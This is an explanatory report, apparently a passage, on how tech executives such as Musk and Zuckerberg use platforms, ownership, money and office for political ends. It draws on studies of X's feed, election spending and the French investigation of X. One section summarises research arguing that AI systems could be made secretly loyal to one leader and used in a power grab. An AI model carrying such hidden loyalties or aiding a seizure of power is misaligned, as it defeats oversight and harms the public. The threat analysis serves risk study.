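# How technology executives have used platforms and companies for political ends, and what it suggests about AI lab leaders

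## How executives turn company power into political power

Like other business leaders, the founders and chief executives of large technology companies hire lobbyists and fund campaigns. Unlike most rich people, they also run social media feeds, messaging apps and satellite networks that voters, politicians and armies rely on, and several own newspapers or broadcasters. Elon Musk controls the social network X, formerly Twitter, and the rocket company SpaceX, which owns the satellite internet service Starlink. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the *Washington Post*. Musk and Zuckerberg also head companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

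Technology executives engage in politics in three ways, which writing about them tends to conflate: they lobby and donate, use their company's product for political ends, and hold public office. Any company or wealthy person can lobby and donate, and US law governs both through registration, limits and disclosure. Only those who control a product can use it for political ends, and few US rules cover that use. An executive who takes public office has the state's authority and an official's duties.

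The rules for political spending are very different from the rules for using a product politically. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces US campaign finance law. Its glossary, *Campaign Terminology*, counts a television advertisement for a candidate as a "public communication" but excludes internet posts unless someone pays to place them on another person's website. By that definition, an owner who moves the same candidate's posts to the top of his own site's feed has made no public communication, though other rules might apply. In *Musk Reinvented Platform Power. We Should Take Heed*, the media researcher Magalhães (2024) calls moderation that serves a political side "perfectly legal" in the United States.

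### The levers

A lever is a means by which control of a company yields political influence. Seven of them recur:

- Feed ranking: software chooses and orders the posts that each user sees, and a change to it can raise or bury a politician's posts for everyone overnight.
- Content rules: the company decides which posts and accounts to remove, label or restore, and so who can speak to its users at all.
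- Messages to users: the company addresses its own customers through its app, home page or email and urges them to press lawmakers.
- Network access: the owner of a communications network decides where it works and for whom, which counts for most when a government or army has no substitute.
- Newsroom ownership: the owner of a newspaper or broadcaster picks its leaders and sets its budget, and can steer what it covers and in what tone.
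- Money: company profits and personal fortunes pay for lobbyists, advertising and canvassers.
- Government posts: the executive takes an official or advisory role and works on policy from inside.

Newspaper owners have pressured governments for as long as there have been newspapers, but political messages to users are newer, because few earlier businesses could reach most of a country's adults in an afternoon. When Australia proposed to make search engines pay media companies for their stories, Google published an *Open Letter to Australians* and encouraged its users to speak out against the bill. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) uses that letter to illustrate the legal scholar Natali Helberger's argument that platforms have "opinion power" of their own and that governments should treat them as political actors, rather than focusing mostly on their users, as current regulation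 does.

US law treats political money differently according to where it goes. A corporation may not give its own funds to a federal candidate. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, however, it may spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures, which are messages that openly call for a candidate's election or defeat and are not coordinated with any candidate or party. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces how a second ruling that year, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, produced the super PAC. The courts reasoned that spending in which a candidate has no part cannot buy the candidate's favours. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, can take at most $5,000 a year from an individual. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums from people, companies and unions if it does not coordinate with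 a candidate. It must disclose its finances to the Federal Election Commission, and it may not accept money from foreign nationals or federal contractors.

That condition still allows some coordination in practice. In March 2024 the FEC told a Texas committee that it could pay for door-to-door canvassing, and consult federal candidates and parties about it, without the payments counting as coordinated spending. The FEC's *AO 2024-01* (2024) explains that canvassing scripts and leaflets are not "public communications", but that giving a candidate the data collected by canvassers below market price would count as a contribution. Super PACs, including one that Musk largely funded, relied on the opinion that same year, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *New Lawsuit Challenges Illegal FEC Opinion That Greenlights Coordinated Spending on Canvassing*, which announces a suit against the opinion.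 In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. It left the separate limits on super PACs and corporations in place, as JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down caps on political party spending with candidates* notes.

### Founder control

At most large companies, a chief executive who wanted to change a product's politics, even at a financial loss, would have to persuade a board of directors whom shareholders can replace. Founder control, a founder's power to decide company matters alone, removes that obstacle. It usually comes from full ownership or from shares with extra votes. Musk did not found Twitter, but he gained much the same power by buying the company and taking it private.

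At Meta, for example, publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg holds about 13.5% of the company's shares and about 61% of its votes, according to the legal scholar Leerssen (2026) in *Shareholder Control and the New Politics of Platform Regulation*. He is also chairman and chief executive, and Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) calls him "our largest and controlling shareholder".

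In May 2026 Meta's shareholders rejected a proposal against this two-class structure by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The Class B shares at the meeting carried 3.42 billion votes, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all Class B stock, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investors' network. If every Class B vote went against the change, the ordinary shareholders who voted for or against it backed it by about 85% to 15%. The exact split is unknown because Meta does not publish results by class, and a proposal to make it do so failed at the same meeting.

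Ownership differs at other technology companies. At Apple and Microsoft, Leerssen finds, the only holders of more than 6% are asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard, which invest for many clients and rarely interfere while the share price rises. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Alphabet, Google's parent, but both gave up their executive roles in 2019. Private companies vary too. Institutional investors hold about 60% of ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, while its founders hold about 20% and its employees another 20%. X is also private. Only litigation revealed that nearly a hundred investors helped finance Musk's purchase, and the size of their stakes remains secret, but the general view is that Musk makes the decisions alone.

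Control of this kind still has limits. Zuckerberg owes legal duties to Meta's other shareholders, advertisers can leave, and staff can resign or talk to reporters. Sean Donahue, writing about public control of platforms, offers a strict test under which Musk controls a platform if and only if it would be whatever way he wanted it to be. Hardly any owner passes that test for every aspect of a platform, but a controlling owner can come close on the rules for posts and the ranking of the feed.

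### Press barons and platform owners

Scholars of the press have studied this problem for decades, and Leerssen's *From Murdoch to Musk* (2025) extends their work to social media. Rupert Murdoch built a group of newspapers and television channels in Australia, Britain and the United States, and politicians in all three countries courted him. The parallel with Musk is that both men control their companies. Most law on media concentration deals with how many companies compete in a market, but Leerssen looks at how many people control each company. By that measure, he finds X and Meta more "oligarchic" than ByteDance, Apple or Microsoft, and somewhat more so than Google, Reddit or Bluesky.

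The comparison draws on a theory by the media sociologist Rodney Benson and colleagues. When many investors share ownership of an outlet, its managers follow a "market logic" and pursue profit. Ownership by one person makes possible a "private logic" and political instrumentalism, in which the owner uses the outlet for ideological or political goals even when this costs money. Leerssen regards Musk as a perfect example. Musk has said he did not buy Twitter to make money, and by some estimates the company then lost at least half its value.

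The losses are weaker evidence than they look. Magalhães points out that X brought Musk standing with politicians around the world, which could earn his other companies far more than the $44 billion he paid for it. If so, Musk may have benefited overall even if the deal was bad for X. Leerssen's article allows for this, weighing three explanations of what Musk and Zuckerberg have done with their platforms: political conviction, the owner's own economic interest, and commercial pressure on the whole industry. The first two are very hard to tell apart from outside because a favour to a politician looks the same whatever the motive.

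The parallel also has limits. Jukes (2025), in *From Murdoch to Musk*, contrasts the more than half a century Murdoch spent building back-door influence with the two years in which Musk got into the US government itself. Ricketson and Dodd (2024), in *Murdoch to Musk*, think Musk is potentially the more dangerous of the two because he often operates beyond the reach of regulators. A newspaper owner also works through editors and reporters, who have a professional code and sometimes a legal right to independence; the European Media Freedom Act, for example, requires measures to shield editorial decisions from owners. The nearest equivalent on a platform is the trust and safety staff, who write and apply its content rules, but no comparable law protects them. At X, they did not prove an effective check on the owner. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *From Mainstream Platform to Far-Right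 Network?* (2026), Magalhães and two colleagues examined more than 1,500 events in the company's transformation and found that decision-making had become centralised, with Musk intervening in person.

### The question about AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI that surpasses top human experts to take over a state, including an established democracy. Until now even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might disobey. Advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to a single leader. The head of an AI project could also make its systems secretly loyal to that leader, and they would build the same loyalty into the next generation, until such systems were at work in the army. A few executives or officials could also keep the strongest abilities in strategy, weapons design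 and hacking for themselves. The result would be a power grab, meaning an illegitimate seizure of power over a state, as distinct from lawful influence such as lobbying or buying a newspaper. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt one, and they think the most plausible route starts with someone who wants much more moderate power. The size of the risk therefore depends partly on the disposition of AI lab leaders, meaning the founders, chief executives and controlling owners of the companies that build frontier models. How technology executives have used the power they already hold is evidence about that disposition, though people disagree about how good the evidence is.

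### Five questions for each case

The cases differ in country, product and scale, and the same five questions make them comparable:

1. What did the executive control? Company filings and court records usually answer this, and the answer is often narrower than the headlines suggest.
2. What did the executive want? Public statements, private messages and testimony bear on this, and so does the executive's own explanation.
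3. What did the executive or the company do? A threat, an order and a change to the software are different acts.
4. What effect did anyone measure? For many famous episodes nobody measured one.
5. What stopped it, if anything did? Courts, regulators, advertisers, employees, rivals and voters have all played this part at one time or another.

The second and fourth questions need separate answers because an effect does not prove an intention. Suppose a platform changes its software and users then see more posts from one party. The owner may have wanted that, but may equally have wanted a favour from the government, followed the rest of the industry, or tuned the feed to hold people's attention without checking which party gained.

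It is hard to tell whether Meta's announcement in January 2025 that it would drop professional fact-checking reflected Zuckerberg's personal politics or pressure across the industry. Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta and announced the change, which suggests the decision was personal. But other companies soon abandoned their fact-checking commitments under a European code of conduct, including LinkedIn, whose owner, Microsoft, has no controlling shareholder. That suggests a pressure common to the industry. Leerssen says Zuckerberg's unusually secure position may also have let him make a break that others then found easy to follow. He considers the question unsettled and proposes comparing companies with different ownership.

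*Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) finds that news sites under the same owner tend to cover the same events, in politics and outside it. Sharing articles to save money would produce that pattern without any political aim. But the sites' tone also converges, mainly in political coverage, and cost-saving explains that less well. This is an association, and it cannot show that any particular owner gave an instruction.

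Executives' own statements are limited evidence of their political motives. Before Congress, the heads of Facebook, Twitter and Google described their content rules as politically neutral. *Beyond Social Media Analogues* (2024) recounts that in court, against Texas and Florida laws that restricted moderation, the companies' side argued that the US Constitution would protect their choices even if politics had partly motivated them. The two positions are compatible, since lawyers routinely argue that a client did not do something and would have been entitled to do it anyway. An owner may also try to swing an election without detectably changing any votes, but the attempt is still evidence of the owner's intentions.

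## Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and its effect on users' politics

Large social media platforms rarely change hands, so Musk's purchase of Twitter gave researchers an unusual chance to see how a new owner affects a platform's users. In April 2022 Musk disclosed that he had bought about 9% of Twitter's shares, then offered to buy the rest. The board accepted, and the deal closed that October. In the months between, Musk criticised Twitter's content rules and promised to lift its permanent ban on Donald Trump. He told advertisers that he wanted a common town square where people could debate a wide range of beliefs.

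### What changed after October 2022

*Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026) describes how Musk changed Twitter after taking over. He dismissed the top executives and then half of the workforce. In November 2022 the company restored the accounts of Trump and several far-right figures. In 2023 it expanded a scheme that shares revenue with popular accounts, renamed itself X, and made an algorithmic feed, the "For you" tab, the default. It also changed the ranking so that users saw more posts from accounts they did not follow, and more from Musk. Users could still switch to the chronological "Following" tab. By autumn 2024 about half of the posts in "For you" came from accounts the user did not follow, up from 37% in 2023, according to *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024).

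Musk summed up his content policy as "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach." The company would delete less and would instead rank objectionable posts lower so that fewer people saw them. Outsiders have a much harder time spotting a demoted post than a missing account.

Users reacted before most of the software had changed. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) tracks engagement with contentious accounts, particularly on the political right, before and after the purchase. Engagement with these accounts rose sharply and stayed high, while any increase for ordinary users was smaller. Accounts with the new blue tick gained nothing extra. Musk's public welcome of contentious speech may have been enough to make its audience more active, though a bias in the algorithm could also have contributed.

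The mix of users also shifted, according to survey data reported by Stray (2026) in *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* Democrats outnumbered Republicans on Twitter by about 20 percentage points before the purchase, and the two were close to even by the 2024 election. Posting changed more, with left-leaning users posting 45% more often than right-leaning ones in 2020 and 5% less often in 2024. News articles are a partial exception, since those in the feeds of 900 users leaned slightly left of centre before the purchase and still did six months later. The data on feeds end in April 2023, when Twitter cut off the researchers' access.

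### Measuring the change in users' views

Serlin and Yorgason followed the same people over time, because comparing people who use X with people who do not would be misleading. Many liberals left X after the purchase and some conservatives arrived, so its users would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind. The study used the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's recurring survey of a standing group of US adults, with answers from 8,362 respondents between January 2020 and September 2024.

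Their method, difference-in-differences, works in four steps:

1. They sorted people by what they had said in May 2021, long before the sale. Those who visited Twitter every day formed one group and everyone else formed the other. People stayed in their group even if they later quit the site.
2. They gathered 145 questions on social and policy matters that the panel had answered both before and after October 2022, and left out questions about parties and their leaders. They put the answers on a common scale with a standard deviation (SD) of 1, on which a higher score means a more typically Republican answer.
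3. For each group they took the change from before the purchase to after it. This removes whatever is constant about a person, such as upbringing.
4. They subtracted the second group's change from the daily users' change. This removes whatever moved the whole country, such as inflation.

Suppose that daily users moved right by 0.020 SD while everyone else moved left by 0.016 SD. The estimated effect would be 0.036 SD. In practice the researchers did all this in one regression:

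answer = β × (daily user in 2021 × after October 2022) + constant for this person on this question + constant for this question in this survey wave + error

The estimated effect of the purchase (β) was 0.036 standard deviations (SD) in the simplest version and 0.057 SD in the highest of six. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st or 52nd percentile. That is small for one person, but it is an average over a large group, and even the lowest estimate equals 34% of the gap between men and women on the same questions and 15% of the gap between Black and White respondents. The effect is also similar in size to that of paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN, which other researchers found moved them left by 0.035 to 0.07 SD, depending on the issue.

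The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the purchase, daily users would have moved in parallel with everyone else. Several checks support this assumption. Daily users were not drifting right before October 2022. Heavy users of other social networks who were not daily Twitter users showed little or no comparable shift, which suggests that the cause was not something affecting heavy internet users in general. Comparing people of the same age, sex, race, education and party barely changed the result. A separate election survey with 2,171 respondents gave a somewhat larger estimate, between 0.05 and 0.15 standard deviations.

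Users' views shifted most on race, the fairness of the economy (including whether billionaires are good for the country) and the war in Ukraine. They did not shift on climate, abortion, same-sex relationships or immigration. Serlin and Yorgason think this pattern roughly matches Musk's own opinions, since he runs an electric car company and has opposed limits on abortion. They also point to his support for skilled migrants, but immigration fits less well, because by 2024 he was also constantly posting against illegal immigration.

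Daily users did not move towards the Republican Party on average. Republicans among them grew fonder of the party and more likely to vote for it, while Democrats became slightly less so. The backlash came from strong Democrats, especially those who stopped using the site daily. Liberals were by far the most likely to leave. People who had given up daily use by 2024 showed no change in their views on issues, while those who stayed shifted by more than the average. Because users chose whether to leave, this comparison cannot prove that leaving kept anyone's views from changing. It does suggest that a platform owner, like a newspaper owner, cannot persuade people who have stopped using the product.

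Serlin and Yorgason think their figure probably understates what an owner could do, because Twitter's users were unusually political and left-leaning, and so harder to move right. The effect was concentrated among moderates and people who seldom follow politics, and platforms such as Instagram or TikTok have more of both. Their argument is plausible but untested. Owners of those platforms might also lose more users by trying, since people who came for entertainment may have little patience for politics.

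### An experiment on the feed

The panel study can't separate the effects of the restored accounts, the departures, the new ranking and Musk's posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the ranking in an experiment run without X's involvement. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active US users of X through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they normally used. About 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. This let them measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who normally used the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the rest. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

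Switching on the algorithmic feed changed users' political opinions. Among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, those moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Their party loyalty and their hostility towards the other party did not change. Republicans and independents appear to account for nearly all of the shift.

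Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, those who had it switched off showed no measurable difference in opinions at the end from those who kept it.

Other data from the study suggest why. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first hundred posts in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and those from news organisations 58% less common. People newly exposed to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, so switching the algorithm off would not remove them.

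This helps to explain an earlier result that many readers had found reassuring. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, worked with Meta to move Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. People spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The experiment only tested switching the algorithm off. If an algorithm changes people's attitudes early and the change lasts, this kind of experiment will find no effect even where the algorithm has mattered a great deal.

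Gauthier and colleagues cannot fully confirm this account. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences left the results intact, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, could make people both choose that feed and respond more strongly to a new one. The results also don't show that Facebook's algorithm had shifted anyone's politics before 2020, because nobody tested moving Facebook users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one. They do weaken the case for one popular remedy, a feed that does not rely on profiling, which European law obliges the largest platforms to offer. On this evidence, the option would do little for people who have already spent years on an algorithmic feed.

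Both studies of X found a shift in the same direction, and neither found a general move between parties. The sizes of the shifts are not directly comparable because the studies measured different people and questions. The experiment measured active users just after their feed changed, with questions about that summer's news. The panel included people who had quit, covered 145 broader questions, and found that the shift persisted two years after the purchase.

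### The reach of Musk's own posts

On 12 February 2023, during the Super Bowl, Musk and President Joe Biden both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles, and Biden's post did better. Musk reportedly then had about 80 engineers change Twitter's algorithm to boost his posts. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) recount the episode and note that Musk seemed to confirm it with a joke picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding a bottle to another labelled "Twitter".

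Traffic data support the report. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) reports that views of Musk's posts rose between 13 and 16 February to about four standard deviations above their level in the first week of the month. Views of Biden's posts showed no similar sustained rise. Musk's posts also received more likes and replies, but each view was no more likely to lead to a like than before. This is what one would expect if software had pushed his posts to more people.

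At the same time, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, were recording what 806 US users saw in their chronological and algorithmic feeds. The algorithm amplified Musk far more than any other account. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed these records. Because the sample leaned heavily left, they matched each right-leaning participant with a similar left-leaning one, which reduced the sample to 376 people. Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of them and in the algorithmic feeds of 179, or nearly half. The second most widely seen account in both feeds was the US president's official account, which appeared in 74 people's chronological feeds and 68 people's algorithmic feeds. News organisations and the satirical site The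 Onion lost the most reach in the algorithmic feed.

These records cover 11 to 27 February 2023, so they overlap with the reported boost and may describe an unusual period. They are still good evidence of what an owner can do. Twitter's software could double one account's audience within days, and there is a credible report that Twitter did this because its owner was annoyed about a football post.

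Engagement with Musk's posts jumped a second time in mid-July 2024. On 13 July a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic compared Musk's account with those of other prominent political figures from January to October that year. After mid-July, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, retweets by 238% and likes by 186%. For the other accounts, the increases were 57%, 152% and 130%.

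Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, explains that the researchers used a statistical test, rather than choosing a date in advance, to find the point at which engagement departed most from its past average. That point was the day of the endorsement, but the test does not show what caused the change. The shooting drew enormous attention to politics that day, and an endorsement from the platform's owner was itself news, so Musk's posts would probably have gained more engagement than other people's even if the algorithm had not changed. X had also restricted researchers' access to data, so nobody could be sure of having every post. Joe Bak-Coleman, an outside researcher who read the paper, said it was hard to tell whether the jump "was intentional or a quirk of a warped algorithm".

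The same study's results are weaker for the parties than for Musk. Five popular Republican accounts had more views than five Democratic ones well before July, and gained about another 950,000 afterwards. Retweets did not differ significantly between the parties before or after July. Some of the Republican gain may be a side effect of Musk's, since his followers overlap with theirs.

### Did Musk tilt the feed on purpose?

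Twitter's feed favoured the right before Musk owned the company. A 2022 study by Twitter staff and academic colleagues compared the algorithmic feed with a chronological one across nearly two million users. The algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of the seven countries studied, as Graham, the co-author of the July 2024 analysis, notes in a later article. The most likely cause is that software built to maximise engagement promotes whichever posts provoke it. An owner's wish to help the right is a very unlikely explanation, because the company then had liberal staff and a mostly liberal audience, and conservatives considered it hostile.

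Musk's politics were already public by the summer of 2023, when the feed experiment took place. He had urged people to vote Republican in the November 2022 congressional elections, and in May 2023 he hosted the launch of the Republican Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign on Twitter. Some defenders of X also point out that the experiment came about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, but given his earlier support for Republicans, this carries less weight.

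Efstratiou and colleagues examined why right-leaning accounts did better in the algorithmic feed. Their regression on 2,667 accounts controlled for how often each one posted agitating material, whether it had a verification badge, and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. With these controls, leaning right made no difference. This suggests that right-leaning accounts did better because they posted more agitating material and got more replies and retweets from Musk, both of which the algorithm favored.

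Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure relative to neutral ones after the adjustment, which complicates that conclusion. The adjustment also controlled for replies from Musk, even though those replies may be one way the owner influenced the feed. A reply from him had the largest effect of any variable in the regression. He interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts and 28 of the left-leaning ones, whereas an even spread would have given 48 and 55. If an owner's replies raise other people's visibility, he can tilt a feed by talking to friends, without instructing any engineer to change it. But the regression cannot establish that the replies caused the gains, since Musk may have replied to accounts that were already rising.

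Evidence from the 2024 campaign is also mixed. Ye and colleagues ran 120 test accounts on X from October to mid-November of that year and collected more than nine million posts. Thirty accounts followed nobody, like a newly registered user. Among the 20 accounts that X recommended to them most, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. But test accounts that followed Democrats and left-leaning media mostly saw more left-leaning accounts, and Musk's account was among those that X showed them unusually rarely. This pattern could come from a default that leans right until the software has information about the user's preferences, or from an algorithm that fills an empty profile with whatever is most popular on a site where conservatives now post more. A crude order to promote the right to everyone would not produce it.

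Stray reviews the same literature and guesses that Musk is not deliberately skewing what users see, though he grants that nobody outside the company can be sure. He thinks right-leaning accounts spread further because their users are more engaged. More recent research, covered in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, found that the posts the algorithm favoured tended to clash with the values volunteers had reported in a questionnaire, especially for Democrats. This also fits an engagement explanation, because people react to posts that anger them and the algorithm treats those reactions as interest.

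In March 2023, X published part of its ranking code, which contained labels marking whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Efstratiou and colleagues think engineers probably used the labels for testing and monitoring. A company might well want such labels to check that a software change had not hurt one party, but it would also need them to favour one.

There is strong evidence that Musk meant to boost his own account, including a report that he ordered it, a matching jump in traffic and a joke in which he nearly admitted it. His intent on content rules was public, since he announced that he would readmit Trump and then did. There is no comparable evidence that he ordered the feed to favour a party. All of these researchers work from outside the company, with less data than they had under the previous owners, because Musk, who could settle the question, restricted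 their access.

### The conservative complaint about the old Twitter

Musk's supporters say that he corrected a bias rather than creating one, and they can cite real cases. In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the *New York Post* published a story based on files from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter blocked users from posting links to the story and locked the newspaper's account, citing a rule against hacked material. It changed the rule within days, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said blocking the links had been wrong. Internal messages that Musk later gave to selected journalists show that staff disagreed at the time about whether the rule applied. The messages suggest that staff made a bad decision in a hurry, more than that they planned to swing the election. Still, the decision suppressed a newspaper's reporting about a candidate's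 family, and it went against the side that already distrusted the company.

On 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, Twitter permanently banned him while he was still president, citing the risk of further incitement to violence. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, defended the ban but said it set a dangerous precedent. The ban shows that a company can remove a head of state from its platform without a controlling owner. Dorsey held only about 2% of Twitter's shares, and managers answerable to an ordinary board made the decision.

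There is also evidence that Twitter reduced Trump's vote before Musk bought it. Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, compared US counties where Twitter caught on early with similar ones where it did not. They found that greater exposure lowered Trump's vote in both 2016 and 2020, and suggest that the site's relatively liberal content persuaded some moderate voters. Neither Serlin and Yorgason nor Gauthier and colleagues found an average effect on actual votes after the purchase, but the studies' methods differ too much to show whether Twitter had more influence before or after it.

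The 2022 study of the ranking found that the old Twitter's algorithm favoured the right, but its users leaned left and its overall effect on presidential voting went against the Republican. Who is on a platform can matter more than how the software ranks their posts. That helps Musk's defenders on one point, because the old bias could exist without anyone intending it. It also means that a new owner can change a platform's politics considerably without changing the ranking, by making one side feel welcome and the other side leave.

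### Musk's interventions in Germany, Britain and France

Abroad, Musk has mostly used X openly, by speaking to a larger audience than any local politician has. In December 2024, two months before a German general election, he posted that only the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, could save the country. He repeated this in the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, arguing that his investments in Germany, where Tesla has a factory, entitled him to speak. In January he interviewed the party's leader, Alice Weidel, live on X and addressed one of its rallies by video. The AfD came second with 20.8% of the vote. That was double its previous result but close to its polling before Musk's endorsement, so any effect on the vote was probably small. The publicity may still have helped the party, which every other party in parliament refused to govern with.

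In Britain Musk attacked the government rather than backing a party. During anti-immigrant riots in August 2024 he wrote that civil war was inevitable. In January 2025 he posted for days about gangs that had sexually abused girls in English towns. He accused Keir Starmer, then prime minister, of failing the victims when he was chief prosecutor, and called for him to be jailed. Starmer defended his record and said that those spreading lies were not interested in victims. The subject dominated British politics for weeks, and in June the government agreed to a national inquiry it had resisted. Musk's posts surely raised the pressure, but opposition politicians and victims had also been asking for an inquiry, and the immediate trigger was an official review that recommended one. Also in January, Musk said that Nigel Farage should give up the leadership of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party,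 but Farage stayed, and Reform led the national polls within months.

The next test is France's presidential election, due in April and May 2027. On 13 October 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of orchestrating online harassment campaigns against European leaders to shape their countries' debates, according to Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). The accusation came amid a wave of protests by high school students. Trump had claimed that France was suffering uncontrolled mass migration, and Musk took up the theme with his 241.5 million followers, calling immigration a gradual invasion and its supporters traitors to their countries.

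Barrot put Musk in a list of foreign threats that also included hostile narratives from Russia, China and Iran and an unnamed Israeli company that he accused of running fake French accounts. This grouping obscures how Musk differs from fake accounts, which deceive people about who is speaking. He posts under his own name, as any foreigner may, but he is the only foreigner who controls the software that decides how many French voters see his posts.

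### The Paris investigation

French prosecutors have been investigating that software since early 2025, after members of parliament complained (Morales, 2026, *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*). The suspected offences include manipulating the platform's algorithms. X denied the allegations in July 2025, called the investigation politically motivated and refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm.

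On 3 February 2026 French police searched X's Paris office with the help of Europol, the European Union's police agency. By then the case had expanded beyond X's feed. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) lists alleged offences that range from boosting far-right extremist content to allowing X's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised fake images of women and children. A conviction over the images alone would not show whether X had tilted its feed.

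Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, and he did not appear. On 7 May the Paris prosecutor's office announced that it had opened a judicial investigation, which puts independent investigating judges in charge. It asked the judges to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation. Under French law, that status makes someone a suspect but is not a finding of guilt. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

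According to Noude (2026) in *Elon Musk*, Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the prosecutor's office, was still pressing for a formal investigation of Musk at the end of August, this time in a book about her work. That decision belongs to the judges, who, unlike academics studying X, can order seizures and question witnesses about what engineers were told to do.

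## Musk's election spending and his post in the US government

In the United States, Musk has added money and a government post to X as sources of political influence. He had been only slightly involved in politics before 2024. By the spring of 2025 he had become the largest donor in a presidential election, helped to defeat a spending bill and taken the lead in cutting the federal government.

### America PAC and the 2024 election

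Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 election. Thadani, Morse and Reston, in *Elon Musk donated $288 million in 2024 election, final tally shows*, used year-end FEC filings to put the total at $288 million or more. Wright and Leeds-Matthews, in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, calculated a slightly higher total from the same filings. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, counts just over $291 million, according to Meyers, in *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*. Only about $1 million went to candidates and parties, under the legal caps, and the rest went to super PACs and other outside groups. Federal contractors are banned from donating to super PACs, but the ban covers SpaceX as a company, not Musk's personal fortune.

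Musk gave about a quarter of a billion dollars to America PAC, a super PAC he formed in 2024. Friends and business allies also contributed, bringing the total to $263 million. The group concentrated on first-time voters and people who seldom vote, according to Fortune (2024), and paid canvassers to knock on their doors in the swing states. The FEC's canvassing opinion of March 2024 allowed the group to plan this work with Trump's staff. The Campaign Legal Center cites news reports of a leaked letter in which the Trump campaign described how it would use the opinion to collaborate with outside groups. The opinion therefore allowed one donor to pay for field work that a campaign would otherwise have had to fund from capped donations.

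Musk also gave $20.5 million to RBG PAC, which ran advertisements defending Trump's record on abortion and linking Trump's views to those of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late liberal Supreme Court justice. ABC17 News reported that the group formed in mid-October and that Musk, its only donor, gave the money on 24 October. Voters did not learn who had paid for the advertisements until a month after the election.

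In June 2025 Musk wrote that Trump would have lost without him. There is little evidence for this, though the election was close enough to make it possible. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than two percentage points each, and would have won the election with all three. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that contact from campaigns had an average effect of zero on whom people voted for in general elections, both in 40 earlier field experiments and in nine of their own. Canvassing is better at getting supporters to vote, which was America PAC's aim, but the quality of the group's canvassing is in doubt. The *Guardian* reported in October 2024 that the group's canvassing app had flagged about a quarter of the recorded visits in Arizona and Nevada as suspicious.

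### The payments to petition signers

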